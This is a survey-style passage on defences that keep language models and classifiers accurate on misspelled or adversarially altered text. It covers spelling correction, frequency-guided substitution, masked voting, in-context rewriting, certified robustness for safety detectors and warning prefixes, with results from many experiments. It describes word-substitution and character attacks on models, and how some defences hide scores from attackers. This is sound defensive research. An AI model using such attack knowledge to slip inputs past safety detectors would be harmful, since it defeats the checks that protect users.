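| In front of BERT | Clean | Inserted letter | Swapped letters | Random word | Word with a similar vector | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
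| Nothing | 92.3 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| Spelling corrector | 91.7 | 90.8 | 88.4 | 59.9 | 70.0 | 78.2 |
| DISP | 92.3 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| Corrector, then DISP | 92.0 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 85.0 |

The spelling corrector was better with damaged letters and DISP with substituted words. Together they recovered 75% of the lost accuracy. DISP does worse on typos because it hides the damaged word, which discards its spelling. Almost any spelling corrector would have fixed the last word of "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", but DISP replaced it with "that", and the classifier labelled the review positive.

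Zhou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy DISP lost by choosing the wrong neighbours. When they restored the original word wherever DISP had marked an alteration, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 84.3%. The other eight points of the gap to clean accuracy came from alterations that DISP failed to mark. The results for random words need some caution, though, because an attack that changes "at its best" to "at its aggrandize" removes the meaning.

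Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) observe in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that synonym attacks tend to replace words with rarer ones. To reverse this, their method takes each word below a frequency threshold, collects the nearest words by vector and the synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database, and substitutes the most frequent of them if it is more common than the word it replaces. One attack had changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a film review, and the method restored both words.

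On SST-2, the attack behind that example lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, from 94.9% to 57.4%. Frequency-guided substitution raised accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 71.0% for DISP. Because substitution also lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 1.8 points, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 8% of reviews are under this attack. Against synonyms chosen at random, it gained only 2.8 points, which raises that threshold to 39%.

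The method's mistakes on clean text are often drastic. It changed "I wholeheartedly recommend this dvd" to "i disagree recommend this dvd", which switched the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. In another review, it changed the name of the skateboarder Tony Hawk to "kevin pitch". Mozes and colleagues tested only sentiment tasks, and a changed name would probably do more harm in a paraphrase task.

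### Detection and repair for instruction-tuned models

Zhu and colleagues went back to spelling in their 2026 experiments on typing errors. They used four instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.5. Each model answered 100 questions from BoolQ and 100 school mathematics word problems from GSM8K. In both sets, a tenth of the words had two adjacent letters swapped. The defence saw only the damaged text, and its designers set the thresholds on separate data.

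The detector combines three signals. Rarity flags a word that is missing from the vocabulary or falls below a frequency threshold. Surprisal is $-\log p(\text{token}\mid\text{context})$, computed with a small language model, and is high when the token is unexpected in its context. Fragmentation is the number of tokens per letter under the defended model's tokenizer. It is higher for "doctro" than for "doctor" because the typo splits into more tokens. A defender needs the tokenizer for this, but not the model's weights.

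Each signal also picks out words that are correct. *Spellcheckers*, a survey of correction programs, reports that a rare word is more likely to be a correct spelling than an error. Zhu and colleagues therefore took a majority vote, which flags a word if at least two signals do. They scored it by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged words that are damaged) with recall $R$ (the share of damaged words that the detector flags):

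$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The majority vote scored 0.77 to 0.81, and fragmentation alone scored 0.70 to 0.75. In the football sentence, "gaol" is both rare and unexpected, so the majority vote would probably flag it. A stricter version of the detector also requires the word to be missing from the vocabulary, so it would not flag "gaol" if the vocabulary contained it.

The repair rule replaces a flagged word with the most frequent vocabulary word within edit distance two, which turns "gaol" into "all". It restored 67.0% of the damaged words, while a conservative version, which allows one change and leaves the word alone if it finds no candidate, restored 69.9%. The smaller search was probably better because the extended edit distance counts a swap as one change. The right word was therefore already within one change, and a wider search could only add wrong candidates.

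Zhu and colleagues also give a false-repair rate of 22 to 25%, without stating what it is a share of. They attribute the rate to the detector, so it is probably the share of flagged words that were undamaged. In a text of 100 words with ten typos, the detector would then find about eight of the typos and also flag two or three undamaged words. The rate can hardly be a share of all undamaged words, because wrongly flagging 22% of the other 90 would produce about 20 false alarms, and F1 could not be much above 0.5.

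The defence restored two-thirds of the damaged words but did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and in one it significantly reduced accuracy. It did no significant damage to clean inputs.

One reason is that a text usually contains more than one damaged word. If each has a 67% chance of restoration, independently of the others, the chance that all of them come back is:

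| Damaged words | All restored |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 2% |

Another test used GSM8K problems averaging 59 tokens, so damaging a tenth of the words means four or five typos in a typical problem. A sentiment classifier can often do without some of the words in a text, but fewer of the words in a mathematics problem are dispensable.

The GSM8K results are more informative than the BoolQ results. In a companion experiment with the same kind of corruption and the same number of questions, accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points on BoolQ and by 14 to 34 points on GSM8K. A defence that recovered two-thirds of the drop would add three to seven correct answers in 100 on BoolQ, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but its effect on GSM8K should have been visible for most of the models. The failure on GSM8K is therefore fairly convincing, while the BoolQ results do not rule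 out a modest benefit. The one significant loss among the eight results is weak evidence of harm, since eight independent tests at the usual 95% level would produce at least one such loss by chance about 18% of the time.

A second nearest-word repair did more obvious harm. It replaced each token flagged by another detector with the nearest form in the vocabulary. This lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B in all three conditions that Zhu and colleagues tried. On BoolQ, accuracy fell from 64% to 53% with keyboard slips and from 83% to 65% with letter swaps, because the repair also changed valid words in the passages.

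### Why a wrong word can be worse than a typo

Zhu and colleagues blame the poor result mainly on replacements that are fluent but wrong. The typo "expkains" keeps seven of the eight letters of "explains", and its odd spelling signals an error. A wrong dictionary word has neither clue. "The winning jail came in the last minute" gives the model less evidence that the topic is football than "the winning gaol" does, and "the winning all" gives it hardly any.

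Later checks can't easily undo the mistake either, because the wrong word is a real one and passes a dictionary check. According to a University of Toronto project on correctly spelled but unintended words, one cause of these errors is automatic correction, which sometimes changes a misspelling to the wrong real word without telling the user.

There is some evidence that models use the fragments of a damaged word. Zhu and colleagues reduced the attention that Llama 3.1 8B gave to tokens with unusual internal vectors. Attention is the weight a model gives to each token as it processes the others. Accuracy fell, by up to 31 points on GSM8K, and they conclude that the model partly reconstructs the intended word from the fragments. But the intervention rescaled attention throughout the text and may have disturbed undamaged tokens too, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests.

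The effect of a wrong word also depends on where it falls. In another test, Zhu and colleagues used mathematics problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Swapping letters in the part needed for the solution lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in irrelevant text of the same length. A corrector that restores most words but ruins an essential one can therefore leave the user no better off.

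### Replacing vectors inside the model

Nearest-neighbour repair can also act on the vectors that a model looks up for its tokens, without changing the text. Zhu and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 GSM8K problems containing keyboard slips. If a token in the damaged problem did not occur within five positions of the same place in the clean version, they replaced its vector with the most similar clean vector from that window. They made the replacement only if the cosine similarity was above 0.3, where 1 means the same direction.

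The procedure replaced about three of roughly 75 vectors per problem. Accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean text, which recovered 26% of the lost accuracy. The procedure can show where the damage lies, but it can't serve as a black-box defence because it needs access to the model's internals. It also needs the clean text, which a defender doesn't have.

In another experiment with letter swaps, Zhu and colleagues restored the clean vectors, the clean attention pattern, or both. Restoring the vectors alone produced a significant recovery in only one of the four models. Restoring both recovered 71% of the gap for Llama, 54% for Mistral and 45% for Gemma, but produced no significant gain for Qwen. From this they argue that text-level repair fails because each method corrects only one of the two kinds of damage.

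That explanation is doubtful for a spelling corrector. If the corrector finds the right word, the model receives the original tokens and computes both the vectors and the attention afresh. In Zhu and colleagues' control, which restored the exact clean tokens, all four models returned to their clean accuracy, as they had to, because the input was then the clean text. A perfect corrector would work, so the problem is the words that a real one misses or gets wrong.

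### Numbers

For some damaged words, no measure of closeness can identify the original. If "48" becomes "84", the result is still a valid number. It is in the vocabulary, is too short to break into unusual fragments, and often fits the sentence as well as the original did. Even if a detector flagged it, 47 other whole numbers are one edit away from 84, counting a swap of adjacent digits as one edit. Frequency doesn't help to choose between them, because the number of apples in a maths problem doesn't depend on how often that number appears in print.

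In Zhu and colleagues' data, damage to numbers accounts for much of the drop in accuracy on GSM8K. In 237 cases where a model had solved the clean problem, it got the damaged version wrong 77% of the time when the letter swaps changed a number and 33% of the time when they did not. Once they controlled for damage to numbers, neither the share of corrupted tokens nor the attention those tokens received had a significant effect.

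The same problem can arise in an entailment task. "The storm killed 48 people" entails "Fewer than 50 people died", but swapping the two digits gives "The storm killed 84 people", which does not. A human reader who saw only the second version would have no reason to doubt it. Strictly speaking, the swap falls outside the definition of text corruption because it changes the meaning, although it is the same typing error as "meltde".

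A damaged number can sometimes be recovered from the rest of the text, for instance when a total appears alongside its parts. A corrector that only compares one word with a vocabulary can't use that context. Jurafsky and Martin describe a simpler policy in Google's spelling corrector, which never changes numbers. This leaves typos in numbers uncorrected, but it prevents the corrector from changing a correct 48 into something else.

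## Voting over several altered copies of the input

A nearest-word corrector gives the classifier one repaired text, so a single false repair can determine the label. Aggregation bases the label on several texts instead. The defender makes several altered copies of the input by hiding, replacing or rewording some of its words, has the model classify each copy, and takes the majority label. If the model also returns a probability for each label, the defender can average the probabilities instead. The defender can also vote over several versions of the instruction in the same way. Each copy requires at least one model call.

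### When a majority helps

Suppose a task has two labels, the defender makes an odd number $n$ of copies, and the model classifies each copy correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

$$P(\text{majority right})=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Voting over five copies raises an accuracy of 70% per copy to about 84%, but lowers an accuracy of 40% to about 32%. Whether it helps or harms depends on whether the accuracy per copy is above or below 50%, because voting amplifies the model's existing tendency.

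Copies of one corrupted text are not independent, however. They all come from the same damaged sentence, and the same model reads them. If "week" has become "weak" and all five copies keep the error, the model will probably misread all five in the same way. The formula still works for a single text if the defender draws its copies at random, with $p$ as the share of all possible copies of that text that the model gets right. But $p$ differs from text to text, and an average of 70% can lead to very different results:

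| Accuracy per copy | Accuracy of a five-copy vote |
|---|---|
| 70% on every text | 84% |
| 90% on half the texts, 50% on the other half | 75% |
| 100% on 70% of the texts, 0% on the rest | 70% |
| 100% on half the texts, 40% on the other half | 66% |

In the last row, the vote is less accurate than a single copy. Good alterations must remove the damage from most copies while leaving enough evidence for the right label, and these aims conflict.

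### Hiding most of the words

Masking replaces randomly chosen words with a placeholder. Say an attacker has altered two words in a text of 20, and the defender masks 14 words in each copy. The chance that the masks hide both altered words is

$$\frac{14}{20}\times\frac{13}{19}\approx 0.48$$

Of the attacker's two altered words, only one remains visible in 44% of copies and both in 8%. With only one altered word, the masks would hide it in 70% of copies. With three, they would hide all three in 32%.

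Each copy keeps only six words, which harms an entailment task far more than a sentiment task. Take the premise "The museum reopened in March after repairs to the roof that cost two million euros" and the hypothesis "The museum closed in March", which together have 20 words. The answer depends on "reopened" and "closed", and only 8% of copies keep both. A copy that keeps "museum", "March", "roof" and "euros" from the premise and "museum" and "March" from the hypothesis looks more like an entailment than the original does. In a 20-word film review with four words of praise, 79% of copies keep at least one of the four. But a copy that keeps "good" and loses the "not" before it will add a vote for the wrong label.

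Topic classification tolerates masking best, because many words in a news item indicate its topic. RanMASK (Zeng et al., 2023) masks words and votes without filling the gaps. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) cites RanMASK's accuracy on AG News, a collection of short news items with four topic labels, as 96.2% with 40% of the words masked and 91.1% with 90% masked. At 90%, an item of average length has about four words left. RanMASK is not a black-box defence, because it requires a separate classifier trained on masked text for each masking rate.

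### Filling the gaps with a language model

A defender who can't retrain the classifier can mask words in the input and have a language model fill them in before classification. BERT is suited to this because it was originally trained largely to guess hidden words from their context. In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, Li, Song and Qiu (2022) made ten copies of each text, masked random words, inserted extra masks between words, and had BERT fill every gap. They then averaged the classifier's probabilities over the ten copies. This takes ten calls to BERT and ten to the classifier per input.

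The idea came from image classification, where a defender adds random noise to a picture and has a generative model remove it, hoping the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. Image methods usually repeat this cleaning many times on one picture. To save time, Li and colleagues instead cleaned several copies of the input in parallel.

In their strongest version, they trained the filling model and the classifier together on perturbed examples, so it again isn't a black-box defence. They also tested an ordinary BERT as the filling model in front of an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, using 100 IMDB film reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Both attacks could choose from 12 substitutes for each word.

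| In front of the classifier | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 10 | 5 |
| One refilled copy | 87 | 20 | 13 |
| Ten refilled copies, averaged | 94 | 72 | 60 |

Against TextFooler, voting over ten copies recovered 74% of the lost accuracy, while using one copy recovered 12%. Part of this difference is probably because TextFooler tries one substitution after another and succeeds as soon as the classifier returns a wrong label. With a single random copy, one unlucky refill during the search is enough to cause a wrong label.

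The defence was much weaker when TextFooler could choose from more substitutes for each word. With 50 substitutes per word, the jointly trained version's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 51.0% on IMDB and from 61.5% to 34.9% on AG News. Li and colleagues suspect that some of these substitutions damage the meaning of the text.

Filling the gaps restores fluency more reliably than it restores the original words. In one attacked review about the end of oil, BERT turned "powerboards" into "skateboards" in two of the four copies that Li and colleagues print. The classifier still rated all four as positive, with probabilities between 76% and 81%. An average IMDB review has 220 words, so it can contain many such errors without being misclassified. In the museum example, a single wrong word can change the label. If the masks hide "closed", a language model might well fill in "opened", and the hypothesis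 then follows from the premise.

The filling model can also reverse a text's sentiment. McDermott, Yang and Mao (2023), in *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation*, point out that both "good" and "bad" fit the gap in "Today was a [Mask] day". Their method therefore accepts a new word only if its vector is close to that of the word it replaces. It masks each word in turn, replaces at most three of the least predictable ones, and classifies the result once, without a vote. An average review in their Yelp data requires about 180 calls to the filling model, one per word, and one call to the classifier.

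The method reversed 79.0% of successful TextFooler attacks on AG News and 75.6% on Yelp, and more than 98% of correctly classified clean texts kept their label. These figures are similar to those for voting, but the test was easier because McDermott and colleagues created the attacks against the undefended classifier and applied the defence afterwards, whereas Li and colleagues let the attacker search against the defended system. Most failed repairs were on texts where the classifier was confidently wrong, since three replacements couldn't undo a strong attack.

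### Three ways to count the same votes

Gietz and Kalita's MaskPure leaves the classifier unchanged. It makes 11 copies of the input, masks 30% of the words in each, and fills the gaps with a separate BERT fine-tuned on texts from the same source. Each input therefore requires 22 model calls. The experiment compared three outputs: the average of the classifier's probabilities, each label's share of the 11 votes, and a score of one for the winning label and zero for the others.

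The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 AG News items. The DeepWordBug attack edits characters, and the TextFooler columns give the number of substitutes per word.

| Output | DeepWordBug | TextFooler, 12 | TextFooler, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.1 | 29.5 | 16.5 |
| Average probabilities | 68.9 | 63.9 | 53.5 |
| Vote shares | 79.2 | 76.3 | 69.3 |
| Winner only | 87.8 | 85.8 | 84.0 |

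The defence barely reduced accuracy on clean text, which stayed at about 96% throughout. Under attack, accuracy was up to 14.7 points higher with winner-only scores than with vote shares. Winner-only scores can't be better at classifying a given text, because both methods pick the same label from the same 11 votes, except perhaps when there is a tie.

The extra points come from showing the attacker less. TextFooler and DeepWordBug use the classifier's scores to find the words that matter most. Vote shares change only in steps of one eleventh, and winner-only scores don't change at all until the label does, so they give the attacker little guidance. Gietz and Kalita accept that researchers need better attacks on majority votes. Their 84% applies to a service that returns only labels and faces this particular attack. The two rules would have the same accuracy on ordinary typos, which involve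 no attacker, but the experiment doesn't measure that accuracy.

### Voting over rewordings

A defender can also ask a language model to reword the whole text instead of hiding words at random. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, call this LLM-TTA (test-time augmentation). Their rewriter, a seven-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2 called Stable Beluga 2, produced four rewordings of each input. The classifier then read these and the original, for nine model calls in total.

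They tried two prompts. In one, they asked for a paraphrase. In the other, called in-context rewriting, they also supplied 16 unlabelled texts of the kind the classifier was trained on and asked for a rewording in that style. They averaged the probabilities for BERT and took a majority vote for T5 and Falcon 7B. Like BERT, T5 is an older model that they fine-tuned for each task. Falcon 7B is an instruction-tuned model, and they gave it 16 worked examples in its prompt.

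Most of the test texts were unlike the training data rather than corrupted. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews had to label film reviews and tweets, and a news classifier had to label articles that a language model had rewritten in the style of social media posts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Classifier | Original only | With paraphrases | With in-context rewriting |
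|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | 52.1 | 55.2 | 57.2 |
| | T5 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 59.8 |
| | Falcon | 46.8 | 45.2 | 43.8 |
| Toxicity | BERT | 53.9 | 64.7 | 61.1 |
| | T5 | 58.8 | 67.2 | 63.8 |
| | Falcon | 59.1 | 58.9 | 58.1 |
| News topic | BERT | 88.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| | T5 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| | Falcon | 25.9 | 27.5 | 27.8 |

In-context rewriting raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points for BERT and 2.7 for T5 across the three tasks. The gain depended heavily on the quality of the copies. When O'Brien and colleagues made them by inserting or substituting random words, BERT became slightly less accurate, whereas translating the text into German and back raised its accuracy by 2.9 points. Using two reworded copies worked nearly as well as using four.

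Voting produced its largest gain on toxicity, but the case for using it is also weakest there. When O'Brien and colleagues simply asked Stable Beluga 2, the model that did the rewording, to classify the unfamiliar toxicity texts, it labelled 71.8% correctly. This was better than any of the voting results and took one call instead of nine. On sentiment and news topics, Stable Beluga 2 was a worse classifier than BERT, so using it only to reword made more sense.

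On news, in-context rewriting raised BERT's accuracy on the restyled articles by 1.2 points but lowered it on ordinary ones by 0.9. By the break-even formula, rewriting improves BERT's overall accuracy only if more than about 44% of the inputs are unfamiliar. For T5, the threshold is 69%. On sentiment and toxicity, rewriting also raised both models' accuracy on familiar text, so the only drawback there is the extra calls.

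Falcon, the only instruction-tuned classifier in the experiment, lost accuracy on sentiment and toxicity. Its news results are not very informative, since its 26% accuracy is about what guessing among four topics would give. The 3.0-point loss on sentiment is more convincing, since Falcon labelled 90.5% of familiar texts correctly on that task. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the method is unlikely to help people who already use a large language model as their classifier.

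A shared bias in the rewordings may contribute to such losses. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) used a single in-context rewrite without a vote and noticed that models often made a sentence more neutral or positive unless it was openly negative. In O'Brien and colleagues' sentiment test with BERT, rewording corrected more errors than it caused on positive and neutral texts, but slightly fewer on negative ones. If all four rewordings make a mildly negative review sound more positive, a majority vote will not remove the resulting error.

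Many inputs don't need a vote at all. A classifier that is sure of its answer will rarely change it over a faithful rewording, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested a version that rewords only uncertain inputs. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the label probabilities,

$$H(x)=-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)$$

which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. With a threshold set on familiar text, this version reworded 57% of the unfamiliar sentiment texts and kept 4.3 of BERT's 5.1 points. The average cost fell from nine calls to about 5.5. The defender needs the model's label probabilities for this, and some interfaces don't provide them.

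### What a certificate guarantees

An attack may fail only because its search was poor, as the MaskPure results suggest. A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) calculate certificates for safety detectors, which are language models that label a request safe or unsafe.

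Let $g(x)$ be the share of all random copies of a request $x$ that the detector labels unsafe, and let the system flag the request if this share reaches a threshold $\tau$. Each copy masks every token with probability $\beta$. Now an attacker replaces $d$ tokens, turning $x$ into $x'$. The masks hide all $d$ of them with probability $\beta^d$, and such a copy is the same whether it came from $x$ or $x'$. At worst, the replacement changes the verdict on every other copy, so

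$$g(x')\ge g(x)-(1-\beta^d)$$

If the right-hand side is at least $\tau$, no choice of $d$ replacements can stop the system from flagging the request. The largest such $d$ is the certified radius. The proof does not depend on how the detector works, so it holds for a hosted model but gives a very pessimistic bound.

The same reasoning applies to the 20-word text with 14 words masked, where at least one of two changed words remains visible in 52% of copies. Even if the classifier labelled every six-word copy of the original correctly, the bound would guarantee the correct label only 48% of the votes after the change, which is not a majority. The bound can certify the prediction against one changed word if the classifier labelled more than 80% of the copies of the original correctly.

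Certifying more words requires masking more of the text. For a majority vote to withstand five changed words, the masks must hide all five in more than half of the copies. This requires masking more than 87% of the tokens, because $0.87^5$ is about one half. RanMASK's result on AG News fits this, with a median certificate of five words at 90% masking. Gietz and Kalita report a median of two words for MaskPure at 60% masking, but the masks would hide both words in only about 36% of copies, too few to support that certificate. They replaced one term of their formula with an estimate, which may explain the discrepancy.

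Chen and colleagues altered only a tenth of the tokens, because a short request becomes unreadable if much more is missing. At that rate an ordinary majority vote can't certify even one replacement. They therefore set the threshold $\tau$ at 0.000046, so the system flags a request if about one copy in 22,000 looks unsafe. They chose this value after testing harmless prompts with 100,000 copies each. Such a low threshold suits a detector that should almost never miss a harmful request, but not a sentiment task, where neither label should be favoured so strongly.

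The table gives the average certified radius over 50 harmful requests. The second method replaces tokens with random ones instead of masking them.

| Detector | Masked tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The guarantee for GPT-4o thus covers about two replaced tokens. When Chen and colleagues recalculated six of their configurations with a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, the average radius was zero. They obtained larger radii by padding each request, leaving its first ten tokens unchanged, and altering a quarter of the rest. The Llama 3 detector then reached a radius of 6.57 with masks and 6.41 with random tokens, but this guarantee covers only replacements within the altered region.

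The certificates also take a lot of computation. Estimating $g(x)$ took a million copies per request, and each copy needs one call to repair it and one to classify it. The full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors. Each certificate holds with only 99% confidence because it rests on a sample. Cutting the sample to 10,000 copies would have lowered the average radius only from about 1.6 to 1.4, but would still have required far too many calls for routine use.

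The certified radius is small partly because changing a few words can change what a text means. Chen and colleagues marked the smallest set of tokens that would have to be removed from each harmful request to make it harmless, and concluded that a detector faithful to the meaning could withstand at most 2.12 replacements on average. GPT-4o's certified radius is close to that limit. In an entailment task, one name or number can settle the answer, so the limit for many items is zero.

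The certificates cover only replacements, not insertions or deletions. They don't cover a typo that splits one token into two, because it changes the length of the sequence. Chen and colleagues also certified a version that alters characters instead of tokens, and the guarantee for the GPT-4o detector covered an average of 3.84 character replacements. That would cover a few letters mistyped as neighbouring keys, or one swap of adjacent letters, which counts as two replacements.

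### Getting a model to repair the copies

The randomly altered copies are hard to read, so Chen and colleagues used a second model to repair each one before passing it to the detector. The main experiments used a diffusion language model, which is trained to reconstruct text from randomly damaged versions. They also tried ordinary instruction-tuned models with a written prompt, which needed several rounds of revision.

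With the early prompts, GPT-4o changed intact words or refused to restore text it classed as inappropriate. It also sometimes filled one mask with several words or left it empty. The final prompt instructs the model to recover the text without answering it, leave existing words alone, replace each mask with exactly one word, and return text without masks unchanged. It also states that the request may be harmful and that accurate recovery helps the detector, and includes a worked example.

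No prompt worked for the smaller models. Vicuna repeated its instructions, Llama 2 repeated parts of them, and Llama 3 sometimes replied "(no output)". When Vicuna or Llama 3 was used to repair the text, the certified radius was zero.

On masked copies, the Llama 3 detector had a radius of 2.76 with GPT-4o and 1.82 with the diffusion model. The GPT-4o radius exceeds the 2.12 replacements that a detector faithful to the meaning should withstand. Chen and colleagues explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the words that made it harmful have changed. This error may be acceptable in a safety detector, but in an entailment task it would replace what the text says with text the model generated from context.

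On copies with random tokens, GPT-4o scored 1.42, against 1.54 for the diffusion model. Nothing marked the damaged words, so GPT-4o had to find them first. It changed too many words, often replacing harmful ones with harmless ones. Chen and colleagues doubt that a better prompt would solve this and suggest fine-tuning the model that repairs the text.

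## Prefixes that warn the model about errors

The user can put a prefix, a short piece of text, before the input to tell the model that the input may contain errors and that it should ignore them. This takes one model call per text, while the voting methods of O'Brien and colleagues and of Gietz and Kalita take nine and 22 respectively. The prefix adds perhaps 20 tokens to each call. It doesn't change the input, so it can't introduce false corrections.

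For a sentiment task, a plain warning might be "This review may contain typing errors. Judge what the writer meant." A longer prefix adds worked examples, such as the damaged review "an absolut deligth" with the label "positive". Users can also automate the search for a good prefix by having a language model propose wordings, trying each on labelled texts and keeping the best. The search needs only the classifier's answers, so it works through an API.

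Some researchers train a short prefix made of vectors instead of words and place it before the vectors of the input's tokens. The trained vectors usually don't correspond to readable text. This method falls outside black-box use because the training needs gradients and most interfaces accept only text.

Studnia, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Defense in the Era of Large Language Models*, made an early comparison of warnings with other defences. They developed prompts that alert the model to possible attacks, used neural models (including the language model itself) to correct typos, and proposed a way to fine-tune the model on corrupted inputs. They report that these defences can increase robustness by up to 20%. That figure is a best case and covers all three defences, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of warnings alone.

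### Plain warnings

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a plain warning on KMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in Korean. The typos affected individual jamo, the letters that make up a Korean syllable block. The prompt included a warning that the question might contain Korean typos and required a single letter as the answer. The warning brought little or no reliable gain, and it made Qwen3-4B, a small open model, less accurate on every type of typo. Reasoning step by step before answering helped most consistently, but it also raised accuracy on clean questions, so part of its benefit was unrelated to typos.

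The answer format may have contributed to the failure, because a model that must reply immediately with a letter can't first write out what a damaged word was meant to be. Giving a model more room to reason doesn't reliably help, though. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to keyboard typos with extended reasoning switched on. They also found that warning Llama 3.1 8B about noise lowered its accuracy in all four conditions they tried.

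### Adding worked examples

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports a much more favourable result on GSM8K mathematics problems with extra characters inserted. Qwen3-30B solved about 44% of the damaged problems without an added instruction, 68% with an instruction, and 79% with a worked example. It scored 94% on ordinary GSM8K problems in a separate test, so the instruction recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy and the example roughly 70%.

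Inserted characters are an easy case for a prefix because every original letter is still in the text, and a model warned about the extra characters can ignore them. When a typo replaces or drops a letter, even a warned model has to infer the original letter.

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) added an explanation of the answer to each worked example for entailment and paraphrase tasks. People wrote a few of the explanations, and the model generated more from them. The explanations improved results by over 6% across five models and eight test sets. But those test sets are hard because they contain misleading sentence pairs, such as two sentences with nearly the same words and different meanings. A model can get better at comparing such pairs without getting better at reading misspelled words.

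### Having the model write its own warning

In *Evoke*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 improve its own instructions. They started from the observation that GPT-4 recognised "pretty" as a positive word but gave the opposite answer for "prettye". Four of the researchers also worked on Studnia's comparison.

One copy of GPT-4 receives the current instruction, along with texts, their correct answers and the model's answers, and revises the instruction to prevent the model's mistakes. A second copy scores each revision from 1 to 10 for clarity, and the best-scoring ones go into the next round. A third copy selects the hardest training examples, because easy ones provide little useful information.

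In the typo experiment, Hu and colleagues changed up to four words in each SST-2 review and each QQP question, with a limit of one character per word. Their example turns "that's pure pr hype" into "tha'cs pure pr hyp", although the first word has changed by two characters. Accuracy on the damaged reviews was about 75% after one round of revision and above 90% after three.

Hu and colleagues compared the instruction from *Evoke* with one from Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), a simpler method in which a language model infers candidate instructions from examples and the program keeps the most successful. APE's instruction contained a note that the reviews had typos but no guidance on handling them. The *Evoke* instruction included detailed advice and did better, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the advice. That is plausible, because its advantage was larger on damaged text than on clean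 text. But it also did better on clean text, so a clearer description of the task must account for some of the gain. A better test would compare the *Evoke* instruction with a copy that lacks only the advice about typos.

*Evoke* also beat the robust encodings of Jones and colleagues, which replaced misspellings with ordinary words before the text went to GPT-4, changing "hallo" to "hello", for example.

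### Correcting first and answering second

In *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025), a model also writes the instructions, but repairing the question and answering it are separate steps. GPT-4o first damages sample questions in one of five ways: jumbled or changed letters, look-alike characters, words out of order, homophones such as "bee" for "be", and irrelevant added facts. It then receives a batch of pairs, each with the damaged question as the input and the original as the output, and has to find an instruction that would turn the input into the output. For jumbled letters in AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, it wrote "Correct the spelling errors and improve the readability of the text", and added that the meaning and the answer choices should stay the same. A language model applies this instruction to every test question.

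The second stage, which Mu and colleagues call guidance, repeats the procedure with corrected questions as inputs and right answers as outputs. For AQUA, the resulting instruction is to solve the problem and choose an option. It contains no warning, because the text should be clean by then.

The ablation removed one stage at a time, using GPT-3.5 Turbo on AQUA, GSM8K and SingleEq (a set of simple algebra problems). The table gives the average accuracy across the three sets, in per cent. On clean questions, the undefended model scored 81.8%.

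| | Jumbled letters | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 72.1 | 68.9 |
| Guidance only | 71.9 | 70.5 |
| Correct and answer in one step | 68.7 | 69.7 |
| Correction only | 76.5 | 73.2 |
| Correction, then guidance | 77.4 | 76.6 |

Correction alone adds more than four points in both columns. Guidance adds another 3.4 points with homophones but only 0.9 with jumbled letters. The 0.9-point gain is uncertain because Mu and colleagues report the full method's GSM8K accuracy as 73.9% in the ablation but 72.9% in their main results.

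The one-step version is most like a warning, since the model has to handle the corrupted text and answer in the same reply. It lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on jumbled letters. Mu and colleagues say this is because recovering the text and reasoning about it compete within a single prompt, but there may be a simpler explanation. They name GPT-4o as an example of a model that could repair the text, and if it did so here, GPT-3.5 Turbo had help from a stronger model that it didn't have in the one-step version.

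Two of the guidance-only prompts for AQUA are warnings, because GPT-4o wrote them after seeing damaged questions. The prompt for jumbled letters begins "Solve problems with scrambled or misspelled text", and accuracy was 57.9% with or without it. The prompt for homophones mentions deliberate spelling errors, and accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.8%, or about nine more correct answers out of 254. With o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the automatic prompt for homophones cut accuracy from 82.3% to 42.5%. The warning probably did not cause this drop, because o1-mini's accuracy also fell, to 48.0%, on questions with irrelevant facts, where the prompt contained no warning.

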